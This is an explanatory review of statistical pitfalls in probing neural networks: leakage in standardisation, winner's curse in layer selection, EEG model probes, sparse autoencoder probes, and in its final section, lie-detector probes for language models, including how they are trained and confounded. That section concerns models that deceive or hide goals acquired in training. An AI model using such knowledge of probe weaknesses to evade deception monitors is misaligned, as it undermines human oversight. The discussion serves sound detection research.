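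In an invented example, nine training examples have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on some coordinate, and the held-out example has the value 10. If the standardisation statistics include the held-out example, the standard deviation rises to about 3.1, and standardising divides the spread of the training values by that amount. A ridge probe with λ/n = 1 then keeps 9% of its unpenalised weight on this coordinate, compared with 50% if the statistics come from the training examples alone.

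The probe has become less sensitive to the coordinate on which the held-out example is extreme. The cross-validation error is therefore too low if the coordinate is noise, which now distorts the prediction less, and too high if the coordinate is informative, because the probe has lost useful signal. Rescaling would not change the predictions if the probe were trained without a penalty until its loss reached the minimum. One example hardly changes the standard deviation of a large dataset, so the problem mostly affects small samples. Researchers can avoid it by recomputing the statistics within each training fold, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did.

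Some researchers standardise each group of examples separately to remove differences between the groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) did this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, in an experiment about dishonest developers. An auditor sends an input to a classifier, and the developer returns either the classifier's real response or its response to a different input. The probe, a small neural network, predicts which response was returned. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and tested the probe on classifiers not used to train it.

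Typical activation sizes differ between classifiers, so a probe could use them to identify the classifier. Every classifier contributes equal numbers of honest and manipulated responses, so identifying the classifier does not reveal the label. But a probe could still learn rules that hold only for the classifiers in its training set. Goyal and colleagues therefore standardised each classifier's hidden activations using that classifier's mean and standard deviation. They then standardised all features again using statistics from the training set.

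The first step used all of each classifier's examples, even for test classifiers. Goyal and colleagues argue that this leaks nothing between the training and test sets, because each classifier belongs entirely to one set. That is true of the classifiers, but Goyal and colleagues also split the input points into training and test sets, and each classifier's statistics mix the two. With about 4,000 responses per classifier, any single point has little influence on the averages. In practice, the method is limited more by the fact that an auditor would have to collect many responses from a new classifier before standardising any one of them.

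Standardising by group can also remove a real signal when groups differ in how often the property occurs. Suppose an activation is 2 during a seizure and 0 otherwise, and seizures make up 10% of one patient's windows and 90% of another's. The patients' means are 0.2 and 1.8. Subtracting each patient's mean gives a seizure window in the second patient the value 0.2 and a normal window in the first −0.2, which shrinks the difference between them from 2 to 0.4. Modest noise would then be enough to confuse the two. Goyal and colleagues avoided this problem because their classifiers all had the same balance of honest and manipulated responses.

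Standardisation can also be applied within a single example, the smallest possible group. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026) do this in *What Linear Probes Miss*, for a different kind of probing in which each example is the weight matrix of one layer from a different network. They standardise each matrix's probe responses using the mean and standard deviation of those responses, to even out differences in weight size between networks. This passes no information between examples, but it also stops the probe from using the overall size of the responses as a clue.

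## Choosing the best layer in brain-signal models

Besides penalty strength and scaling, researchers have to choose which layer of the network to probe. Many fit a probe to every layer and report the best score. On a small test set, the best probe can appear to succeed even if no layer holds any information about the property being probed.

### How well the best useless layer scores

Suppose a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels. Its AUC averages 0.5 over many test sets but varies from one to the next. Hai and Li give the standard deviation for a probe fitted on other data, with n₁ positive and n₂ negative test examples:

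σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂))

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the standard deviation of a useless layer's score is √(101/30,000), or 0.058. If 32 useless layers have independent errors, the best one scores on average 2.07 standard deviations above 0.5, or about 0.62. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, the best one scores about 0.54.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) describe it in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, for researchers who compare several prompts on the same labelled texts. The bias there comes from keeping the top score on a finite sample. Training plays no part, because the language model's weights never change.

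Layers of a real network are far from independent. Each layer usually changes the activations only a little, so probes on neighbouring layers tend to get the same examples wrong. Suppose the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ. Each layer's error then has a part that all layers share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it does not affect which layer scores highest, and the top layer's average advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the best of the 32 useless layers scores about 0.54 instead of 0.62.

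Layer selection had small effects on scores in two studies of language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes twelve layers per model and chooses the layer for each test fold using the other two folds. Choosing the layer with the best test score instead would have raised the score by only 0.001 to 0.019, averaged within each task. An early version probed every fourth layer, so deeper models had more layers to choose from, which could have made larger models look better. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 on the study's measure, a partial correlation, so the choice among them hardly affected the result.

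The effect is harder to dismiss in Hai and Li's own scan of layers. They advise against probing the last layer because it never had the highest AUC in eight comparisons (two models and four demographic attributes) when 30% of sentences carried a marker. The best layer beat it by 0.9 to 6.0 points. But if the same scores are used to pick the best layer and measure its lead, the lead cannot be negative. With 300 sentences, σ₀ is 0.033, and the best of 12 independent, equally good layers would beat the last layer by about 5 points on average. Correlation between layers would reduce this expected lead, so the larger observed leads may be partly real. The last layer's failure to win is weaker evidence, because any given one of 12 equally good layers would win none of eight independent comparisons about half the time.

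A separate test set removes the optimism because its examples played no part in choosing the layer, so the chosen layer's score on them is right on average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, chooses among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data and reports results on other datasets.

### Nested cross-validation

When data are too scarce for a separate test set, researchers often choose settings by cross-validation and then report the winning cross-validation score. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) measured how much this practice understates the error rate. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 examples, 20 per class, with 6,000 features that did not differ between the classes. They tuned one setting of a simple classifier by ten-fold cross-validation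 and recorded the lowest error rate. This rate averaged 37.8% and fell below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. On 20,000 new examples, the tuned classifiers were wrong 50.0% of the time.

Varma and Simon also explain why this happens with any noisy estimate. Suppose K candidates are equally good, and each estimate is independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The highest-scoring candidate then looks better than it is with probability 1 − (1/2)ᴷ, which is about 97% for five candidates.

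Nested cross-validation, which Mehrafarin and Konstas used to choose penalties, avoids this bias by making the choice separately within each training portion. In a layer sweep, the chosen layer may differ between folds, so the average score describes the whole procedure of choosing a layer and fitting a probe to it, rather than any particular layer.

On the data without a signal, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2%, slightly worse than the 50% expected by chance. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 examples instead of 40, but a smaller sample cannot make a classifier worse than chance when there is nothing to learn. A likelier cause is that removing one example leaves its class with 19 examples and the other with 20. The smaller class's average is then noisier and tends to lie slightly further from the removed example.

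Noisy scores can also lead to a worse choice. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned a kernel ridge classifier, a nonlinear relative of the ridge probe, on many samples of 64 points. The cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the average error on new data began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps because further tuning fitted chance patterns in each sample.

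They then compared two ways of evaluating the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. Choosing its two settings once on all the data, before cross-validation, gave a lower error rate on every dataset than choosing them again within each fold. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, which is often as large as the difference between competing algorithms.

This bias may not cancel out even when a study treats every method the same way. Cawley and Talbot found that, in another common protocol, the bias gave the largest advantage to the method whose settings were chosen using the noisiest scores. The same problem can arise when comparing the best layers of two networks if one network's scores vary more from layer to layer.

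### Six EEG models, probed at every stage

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested the choice of layer on brain recordings in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*. They used five public networks, including CBraMod from the seizure study, and one they had built themselves. At each stage of a network, they averaged the activations over all tokens, standardised them on the training split and fitted a logistic probe with C fixed at 1. They did the same for an untrained version of each network.

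Let M_s be the score of stage s, and let ŝ be the stage with the best validation score. Jeon and colleagues define two quantities on the test set:

gap = M_ŝ − M_output

selection penalty = maxₛ M_s − M_ŝ

The gap is positive if the chosen stage scores higher than the network's final output. The penalty is how much higher the reported score would have been if the stage had been chosen on the test set instead.

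They calculated both for 36 cells, one for each combination of three datasets, six networks and two sets of weights (trained and untrained). On APAVA, the probe distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. On BCI IV 2a and Lee2019, it predicts which movement a person is imagining, from four options and two options respectively. The score is accuracy on BCI IV 2a and AUC on the other two datasets.

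The penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one cell. In nine cells, the gap was positive with the stage chosen on the test set but below −0.01 with the stage chosen on validation data. In 11 cells, a peak of more than 0.01 survived. The results by dataset, with 12 cells each, are:

| Dataset | Test windows | Mean penalty | Gap reversed | Peak survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | 159 | 0.075 | 5 | 5 |
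| BCI IV 2a | 1,152 | 0.016 | 2 | 3 |
| Lee2019 | 2,600 | 0.011 | 2 | 3 |

APAVA accounts for about three quarters of the total penalty. Its test windows come from only four people, so they hold less independent information than the same number of windows from more people would. The average penalty of 0.034 therefore mostly reflects one small dataset and is a poor estimate of the penalty on the others.

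The average is also hard to interpret because no stage can beat the maximum. The penalty can't be negative, so any noise makes the average positive. To see what else goes into it, let T_s be the score stage s would get with unlimited test data, and let t be the stage that wins on the actual test set. If the test set is independent of the validation set, then on average

penalty = (M_t − T_t) + (T_t − T_ŝ)

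M_t − T_t is the winner's curse on the test set, and it is the only part that inflates the score. T_t − T_ŝ is the real difference in quality between the two stages, which is large when a noisy validation set has led to a poor choice. With an unlimited test set, M_t − T_t would vanish, but the penalty could still be large.

LuMamba, one of the public models, probably illustrates a poor choice of stage. On APAVA, its output stage scored 0.975 and its best stage 0.981, so choosing the stage on the test set would have shown a gain of only 0.006 over the output. Choosing it on the 157 validation windows led to an early stage that scored 0.836 on the test set, 0.145 below the best stage. Most of that shortfall likely arose because the validation set was a poor guide to which stages were good.

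The reversals are more informative than the average because a stage chosen on validation data can score above or below the output. A stage chosen on the test set can never score below the output, because the output is one of the candidates. Choosing on the test set gave an intermediate peak in 33 of the 36 cells and a tie in the other three, which would suggest that intermediate layers almost always beat the output. In nine of those 33 cells, however, the stage chosen on validation data scored below the output. A reversal means that the evidence for the peak depended on the data used to choose it, although, as the LuMamba case shows, it does not prove that the output is the better layer.

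Choosing the layer on the test set would also have exaggerated the benefit of pretraining. The mean penalty was 0.047 for trained networks and 0.021 for their untrained counterparts, so the trained networks' apparent advantage would have been 0.026 larger. Two thirds of this difference comes from APAVA.

Five of the 11 surviving peaks are in untrained twins. The largest peak is in Jeon and colleagues' own model on Lee2019, where an early stage scored 0.709 and the output scored 0.507. That gap of 0.202 is only slightly larger than the 0.183 gap in the model's untrained twin, so the peak comes mainly from the network's design. Jeon and colleagues had also used probe scores on Lee2019 to decide which design changes to keep. Choosing the stage on validation data cannot correct for that earlier selection, so they flag the Lee2019 results.

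Validation-based selection can be unstable. The public model LUNA beat an untrained copy of itself on APAVA by 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because several stages had nearly equal validation scores and selection picked a different one in each run. Jeon and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of all layers, which lets readers see such near-ties.

### Untrained twins and band power

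A well-chosen layer may score just as well without pretraining, and for EEG a few hand-made features may be enough for a good score. Jeon and colleagues therefore compared each network with an untrained copy and with a band-power baseline. For each electrode, the baseline computes the logarithm of the signal's power in five frequency bands, from 0.5–4 Hz up to 30–75 Hz. It then fits the same logistic regression to these values on the same data split.

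They ran these comparisons on four more tasks and used validation data to choose the stage. The P300 in the table is a brain response to a target stimulus. The ranges cover all the networks tested.

| Task and measure | Chance | Trained | Untrained | Band power | Trained beats twin | Trained beats band power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 detection, AUC | 0.5 | 0.588–0.795 | 0.568–0.763 | 0.589–0.594 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
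| Sleep stages, balanced accuracy | 0.2 | 0.366–0.596 | 0.360–0.601 | 0.511–0.520 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Emotions, macro-F1 | 0.125 | 0.147–0.168 | 0.136–0.174 | 0.177–0.190 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Imagined movement, accuracy | 0.25 | 0.278–0.370 | 0.288–0.379 | 0.514–0.516 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A pretrained network can beat band power and still score below its untrained twin. On sleep stages, this happened with three of the five networks that beat band power. Only CBraMod and another public model, LaBraM, beat both. P300 detection is the best case for pretraining, since the same five networks beat both their twins and band power.

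An untrained twin is a single random draw of weights. When Jeon and colleagues drew random weights twice for each of 18 combinations of network and dataset, the two scores differed by 0.030 on average. The largest difference was 0.115, for LaBraM on APAVA. By that standard, the results on emotions are ties, because the three trained networks that scored below their twins were only 0.003 to 0.008 lower. CBraMod's advantage of 0.135 on sleep stages is well beyond the usual difference between draws.

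Pretraining might be more useful when labels are scarce, so they repeated the comparison on the three original datasets with only 10% of the training labels. The trained network's advantage over its twin grew by more than 0.02 in only 5 of the 18 cases, and in three of those it still performed worse.

The poor results on imagined movement may depend partly on the probe's input. Imagining a hand movement mainly changes rhythms between 8 and 30 Hz on one side of the head. Band power keeps a separate value for each electrode, while averaging over tokens can mix the two sides. Jeon and colleagues replaced the plain average with a trained weighting in two networks, but scores fell in all six tests. When they trained all of CBraMod's weights on Lee2019, however, it reached an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.733 to 0.743 for band power. Probing the frozen network therefore underestimates how useful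 it can be after training on the task.

A coding error in their own model makes its first layer pass mostly frequencies below 1 Hz and almost nothing between 8 and 30 Hz. The model still outscored the five public networks on every test of imagined movement with frozen weights. This also suggests that a linear probe can recover little of the 8–30 Hz signal from the public networks' averaged activations.

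Whether a network beats hand-made features also depends on which features are used as the baseline. *SpecBraM* (2026) uses a richer set for sleep stages, including the power at every 1 Hz step from 0.5 to 45 Hz. With the same probe on two datasets, these features scored 0.764 and 0.723, while the best of three existing EEG networks on each dataset scored 0.752 and 0.658. On one of those datasets, ISRUC, five of Jeon and colleagues' six networks had beaten the five-band baseline. The studies used different window lengths, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a baseline can clearly be too simple. SpecBraM's own network, trained to predict band power in masked parts of the signal, scored higher than the richer features, at 0.792 and 0.743.

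### When a probe finds nothing

Small samples can also make a probe miss information that is there. Hai and Li begin with an imagined audit for gender information in a language model. The probe has an AUC of 0.70 on a corpus where about 30% of sentences mention gender, but the same probe on the same model scores 0.55 on 100 sentences with fewer such mentions. Their experiments support the higher figure. When 30% of 300 sentences had a marker, AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.73 across six models and four attributes.

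Between the audits, the share of sentences with markers falls from 30% to 5%, which lowers the highest AUC a probe can reach from the 0.755 calculated earlier to about 0.55. The smaller sample also makes the result harder to distinguish from chance. With 50 sentences per class, 0.55 is less than one standard deviation above 0.5.

Their theory turns this into a sample size. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real signal, the number of balanced test examples must be about

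n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / (3 (AUC − 0.5)²)

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for those two rates. An AUC of 0.70 needs about 50 examples, but an AUC of 0.55 needs about 820. With 100 examples, a test would miss a true AUC of 0.55 nearly four times in five. Hai and Li therefore recommend calling such an audit "underpowered", not calling the model "unbiased".

The formula assumes one held-out test set. Pooled cross-validated scores from random features had a spread of 1.2 to 1.3 times σ₀, because probes in different folds share training data. To be safe, the study uses 1.4σ₀, which nearly doubles the required sample. Splitting the same data in new ways does not replace new examples. When five such splits were treated as independent, the study's test gave false positives on pure noise 22% to 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

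More flexible probes did not help either, because with only 300 examples their extra flexibility mostly added noise. Linear probes detected the attribute in 69 of 72 combinations of model, attribute and share of marked sentences, compared with 53 for small neural networks and 46 for kernel classifiers.

A larger test set makes a failed probe more informative, but only about the layer and the kind of probe tested. A linear probe on the output stage of Jeon and colleagues' own model scored 0.507 on Lee2019's 2,600 test windows. If those windows are roughly independent and balanced, σ₀ is 0.011, so that stage can hold at most a weak signal for a linear probe to find. This result doesn't extend to the whole network, because an early stage scored 0.709.

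## Sparse autoencoder features compared with ordinary probes on 113 datasets

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a language model's activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any one input, and learns to reconstruct the vector from that list. Researchers call these numbers features and can often describe one in words, such as "mentions of living rooms", by looking at the texts where it is not zero.

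If a sparse autoencoder feature represents a concept, a probe for that concept needs only a few features as inputs instead of thousands of activations. It should then need fewer labelled examples and be less affected by wrong labels. The autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack, and any advantage has to come from making the concept easier to learn.

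In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences or places in Manhattan. They ran most tests on the language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B, using the activations at the last token of each text.

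They fitted five kinds of baseline probe to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each had ten settings. For logistic regression, these were values of C from 0.00001 to 100,000. For an autoencoder probe, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. Using both feature counts with each of three autoencoders, which had about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features, gave six probes per task.

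### Choosing a method without the test set

The comparison imitates a researcher who has to pick a probe before seeing the test data:

1. Tune each method's settings by validation AUC.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
3. Add the autoencoder probes to the candidates, pick again by validation AUC and record the test AUC of the new choice.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

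The difference is what the researcher gains from having autoencoder probes available, including any loss from picking one wrongly.

Picking the best autoencoder probe by test AUC would make autoencoder probes look better than the baseline even when they are not. In an invented example, one baseline and nine autoencoder probes all have a true AUC of 0.80, and each test score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the nine autoencoder scores then averages 0.83, and it beats the baseline in nine tasks out of ten because each of the ten probes is equally likely to score highest. If the researcher picks by validation AUC instead, the chosen probe's test AUC averages 0.80.

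In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that when they took the highest test AUC during the project, autoencoder probes seemed to outperform ordinary probes on some very noisy datasets. When they chose by validation AUC, they could not reliably find the better method.

### Results with clean labels

Under standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples, the rule picked an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. In the other 99 tasks both steps picked the same baseline, so the fall comes entirely from those 14. Noisy selection may be enough to explain the fall. Validation used a fifth of the training examples, at most about 205. With so few, the measured AUC of a probe whose true AUC is 0.80 typically varies by about 0.03, so a slightly worse probe will sometimes get the highest score.

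Kantamneni and colleagues then tried 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples and 19 class ratios from 5% to 95% positive. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average gain at any size or ratio, although the rule selected them on up to 40 datasets.

With very few examples, most methods reach a perfect validation AUC, and the study breaks ties in favour of autoencoder probes. The tie rule therefore determined many of the choices at the smallest sample sizes. Those results show the effect of preferring autoencoder probes by default, and do not test whether validation data can be used to tell when to choose one. Autoencoder probes also scored lower on average in a direct comparison without the selection rule. Results on Llama were similar, though autoencoder probes did clearly better on a few tasks.

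### Noisy labels and shifted inputs

Selecting a method on validation data relies on those data resembling the test data. When Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels at random, the validation labels were corrupted too, while the test labels stayed clean. They decided that a sensible researcher would not use such data to choose a method, so they fixed one logistic probe and one autoencoder probe in advance and compared them.

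Random flips do not favour either kind of probe, but they do make validation scores less informative. With balanced classes and a share f of labels flipped,

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(true AUC − 0.5)

When 30% of labels are flipped, a true AUC gap of 0.05 between two methods shrinks to 0.02, while the sampling noise stays about the same. Failing to find a better method by validation AUC is therefore weak evidence that neither is better. The direct comparison is stronger evidence. In it, the autoencoder probe scored lower on average, though it scored higher on many individual datasets.

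An earlier post by Subhash and Josh had reached the opposite conclusion, in favour of autoencoder probes. These probes won on over 40% of datasets when 30% of labels were flipped, and on over 60% at higher rates. They also won 35% of comparisons with fewer than 34 clean examples. The post now opens with a note that reverses its conclusion. Its win rates were also a poor guide to the average gain, because autoencoder probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when examples were few.

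Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on shifted inputs, such as translated text or text with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The validation data came from the original inputs, so they again compared two fixed probes, and logistic regression usually did better than the sparse autoencoder probe. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French text, where it did not respond to the translated phrase at all.

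The researchers used this autoencoder for the test because written descriptions of its features were available. It had fewer active features per input than the autoencoders in the main comparison. The researchers had found that more active features make better probes, so their choice may have made the autoencoder probe look worse. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, but the two teams overlap, so this is not a fully independent replication.

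### Which way the earlier choices tilt the result

Kantamneni and colleagues probed layer 20 of Gemma because the baselines scored best there. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* argues that this favours the baselines, since a concept might correspond to a few features at another layer but not at layer 20. An ordinary probe can still combine many weakly related activations, while a probe limited to 16 features cannot draw on as many. The commenter proposes including every method at several layers among the candidates. Someone replied that the point is right in principle but would probably make little difference. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) reused layer 20 for a later comparison on spam in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, so any advantage for the baselines carried over.

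Narrowing down the autoencoders by test AUC favours the autoencoder probes, as the study acknowledges, but probably not by much, because the choice was based on averages over all 113 datasets. If the error on one dataset has a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the example above, the error of an average over 113 independent datasets has a standard deviation of about 0.002. Picking the best of nine would then inflate the average by about 0.003, compared with 0.03 on a single dataset. The autoencoder probes lost despite this advantage, so it cannot explain the negative result.

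The limit of 128 features probably hurt the sparse autoencoder probes more. On most datasets the scores were still rising at 128, and Tyagi and Heimersheim use 1,024 features because the gains only begin to taper off at around 512. They also point out that the study chose features by the difference between class averages, without correcting for scale. Suppose one feature averages 20 in one class and 18 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10, while another averages 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The rule ranks the first higher, although the second separates the classes far better. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, correcting for scale helps when a probe uses fewer than 32 features, so the 16-feature probes may have been weaker than necessary.

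The baselines and autoencoders had similar numbers of candidates, about 50 and 60 respectively. But the study used autoencoder features only in logistic regression, while it also used raw activations in trees and neural networks. Using the same list of C values also doesn't ensure equal tuning, because the study penalised squared weights on raw activations and absolute weights on autoencoder features, which sets many of those weights to zero. This difference may not matter much, since *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reported no change in performance when it varied the type of penalty.

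Autoencoder probes also require choosing features, a step that ordinary probes lack. If researchers use the validation labels to choose them, validation will overstate how well those features perform. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this leakage by repeating feature selection and standardisation within each training fold while choosing C.

The study is good evidence that these ready-made autoencoder probes add nothing on average at the layers tested, but weaker evidence about the best probe someone could build from autoencoder features.

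### How stronger baselines changed earlier findings

The most prominent positive result came from Anthropic. In a report they describe as preliminary, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a small advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset about biological weapons. They represented each text by the highest value each feature reached on any token, and for the baseline, they did the same with each coordinate of the raw activations. Taking the maximum suits features, which are mostly zero until their concept appears, but there is little reason to expect single activation coordinates to behave that way.

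Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, which learns where in the text to look. With xₜ as the activation vector at token t, it computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v reads the concept from it. Autoencoder probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used the highest value over all tokens. The latter figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use all tokens and validation AUC was used to choose between versions on both sides.

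These percentages rest on few wins. The text describes 60 datasets, but the results table lists 46, and the three figures match 1, 9 and 4 of those. The ordinary last-token probe already scored at least 0.99 on 21 of them, which left almost no room for improvement. Here are the test AUCs for four of the harder tasks:

| Task | Ordinary probe, last token | Best of six autoencoder probes | Ordinary probe, learned weighting |
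|---|---|---|---|
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Text is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Two sentences are logically neutral | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

Each score in the autoencoder column is the best of six test scores, so it is slightly too high. On the first three tasks, autoencoder probes clearly beat the last-token probe, but most or all of the advantage disappears when the ordinary probe can also use the whole text.

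Pooling over tokens does not explain every disagreement in the literature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a positive study and this negative one both examined pooling. To find out why the results differ, researchers would have to match the model, data, feature selection and classifier.

### Replies and re-tests

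Later studies have mostly agreed that ordinary probes predict better. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found this when testing whether a model recognises that a question is answerable. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic probes recovered those features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. Mislabelled text cannot explain this gap. But the probes trained on two million labelled activations, so the result doesn't show which method is better when labels are scarce, which is where autoencoder features were supposed to help.

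*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) tested a new type of autoencoder, which beat existing ones on the 36 probing tasks in SAEBench, a broader set of tests for autoencoders, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. The paper also says that improved autoencoders have "addressed these objections" to autoencoder probes, but its results on the 113 datasets do not support this claim. Its raw-activation baseline is also weak, because it uses only as many coordinates as the autoencoder probe uses features (between 1 and 32 on SAEBench), whereas an ordinary probe uses all 2,304.

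Goodfire, an interpretability company, replied that evaluations with clean labels and little distribution shift may underestimate autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues did test noisy labels and distribution shift, but they used only eight shifted tasks and made the label errors random, whereas real labelling errors tend to follow patterns.

### Predicting a concept and encoding it

Other critics question what comparing predictive performance can show about autoencoders. Sam Marks disputes that probing with a few features tests whether autoencoders represent concepts crisply. A commenter under *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* argues that even a perfect autoencoder, with one feature for every concept the model uses, might predict less accurately than ordinary probes. A dataset's labels need not match the model's concepts, and an ordinary probe can fit the labels even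 when they don't.

A feature can score highly without encoding the concept in the label. One feature distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often. Another feature picked out each of three news topics with an AUC of about 0.99, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to text length. Ordinary probes scored 1.000 on at least two of those topics and may also have relied on length.

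A feature can also match a concept better than its score suggests. One feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to relabel 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the dataset's on 25% of them. On those disputed sentences, the feature agreed with the majority label much more often than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels did. Across all 1,000 sentences, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate when measured against the majority labels.

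## Lie detectors selected on validation data unlike their use

The 113-dataset study tested shifted inputs as a side experiment, but lie detectors are always used on them. Researchers most want to catch the lies of a highly capable model hiding a goal it acquired in training, and nobody has a collection of such lies. Researchers therefore train and tune probes on simpler lies and hope the probes also work on the lies they care about.

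*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes two hopes for these probes. The weak hope is that a lie detector can serve as one auditing tool among many, which it could do even if it only responded to misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that it can support high-confidence claims about beliefs, for example that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. This would require a probe that tracks belief itself.

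### How researchers train a lie detector

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Researchers usually produce training examples by instruction. In a much-copied design from 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research placed each factual statement after an instruction to be honest, and again after an instruction to be deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probe receives activations from all but the last five tokens of the statement, so it might get "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

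The remaining words are identical in both classes, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. The designers hope this difference reflects an intention to deceive.

Cooney and colleagues use a follow-up question instead. They instruct a model to answer honestly or to lie about which country a city is in, then ask it "did you lie?" and train the probe on the activations at its yes or no answer.

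### Fifteen personas and three confound tests

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes and a new one on falsehoods from role-play. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Each model answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas who reject the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. After human review, 1,486 questions remained, which gives 8,916 responses.

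They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the default assistant. This is debatable, because a model playing a flat-earther is not clearly deceiving anyone. They defend the choice on safety grounds, since users see the same false content whether the model is deceiving them or playing a role.

In these data the system prompt, which sets the model's role, gives the label away. Every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. A classifier that read only the system prompt would have an AUC of 1. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version, in which both answers follow the persona prompt. They also built three tests that reverse the usual link between truth and something else:

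- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, so the wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves the model free to disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the format and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

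### Layers 4 and 5

Von Klinski and colleagues chose each probe's layer by holding out part of the probe's training data and taking the earliest layer with the highest validation AUC. On Llama, which has 80 layers, this gave layers between 18 and 34 for most probes, but layers 4 and 5 for two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes. These two are the instruction-pair probe and the self-description probe. The self-description probe is the difference between the activations at "Yes" and "No" in answer to "Are you being deceptive?".

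For their main results, von Klinski and colleagues replaced these two layers with 22 and 36, which did best on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play. They say that this gives the two probes an advantage and matches how the original authors chose layers. These are the AUCs for both choices:

| Probe and layer | Models' own responses | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
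|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| Instruction pairs, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Self-description, layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| Self-description, layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Eight of the ten scores from the early layers are within 0.1 of chance. The later layers give stronger signals, but these don't always track truth. The instruction-pair probe at layer 22 has an AUC of 0.170 in the compliance test, so it separates the answers fairly well but in the wrong order, and reversing its sign would raise the AUC to 0.830. Reversing the sign of the self-description probe at layer 36 would not fix it, because it ranks almost every pair correctly in one test and every pair wrongly in another.

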